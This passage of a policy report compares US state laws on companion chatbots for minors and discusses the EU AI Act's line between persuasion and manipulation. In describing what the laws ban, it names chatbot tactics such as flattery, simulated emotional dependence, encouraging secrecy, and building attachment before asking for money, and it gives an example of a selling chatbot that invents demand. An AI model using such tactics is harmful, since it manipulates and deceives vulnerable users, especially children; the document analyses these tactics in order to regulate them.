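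### US rules on companion chatbots

Several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which aim mainly to protect children. This table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*:

| Law | Takes effect | Rules most relevant to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
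| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is an AI if users could think otherwise; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | For minors, no simulated emotional dependence and limits on rewards that prolong use |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | For minors, no excessive praise, discouraging of breaks or encouragement to withdraw from family |
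| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | For minors, no flattery, encouragement of secrecy or pretence of being a real person |
| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | For minors, memory of past chats off by default; risk assessments and independent audits |

Only the first of these is in force in December 2026, and SB 1119 will replace its rules for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's new measures also limit children's chatbot sessions.

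Several upcoming rules address influence that grows with repeated contact. Washington's, the most direct, bars chatbots from asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That would interrupt schemes that build attachment before asking for money.

Turning off a chatbot's memory may protect people less than lawmakers hope. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model notes on earlier chats made little difference to how attached users became. But turning memory off would make it harder for a chatbot to exploit something a child told it weeks before.

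These laws do not address most of the bargaining and persuasion cases. The three West Coast laws exempt customer service bots, a category that could include many selling agents, and adults get few protections beyond notices and procedures for users at risk of self-harm.

### Do the rules also catch honest persuasion?

Good advice can use the same methods as manipulation. A chatbot that encourages someone to get a cancer test may praise them, appeal to their feelings and return to the subject after they refuse. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst whom Levy quotes on New York's law, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar problem with Washington's law, which bans "excessive praise" without defining it. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold towards a child who needs encouragement.

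The EU's ban covers only techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. *Recital 29* of the AI Act says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. According to DLA Piper, the guidelines allow persuasion that appeals to reason and emotion if it explains the AI system's objectives and how it works. The screening chatbot could meet that condition by telling people that it is meant to get them tested, but the bicycle seller could not explain its objectives honestly while inventing demand.

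Openness also has a drawback for honest persuaders. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect and made people think worse of the campaign behind it. Some of that loss is easy to defend, because it removes influence that depended on people not knowing the chatbot's aim. But people may also have discounted sound evidence because they distrusted its source. The chatbot argued about contested policies with no clearly right answer, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from each.
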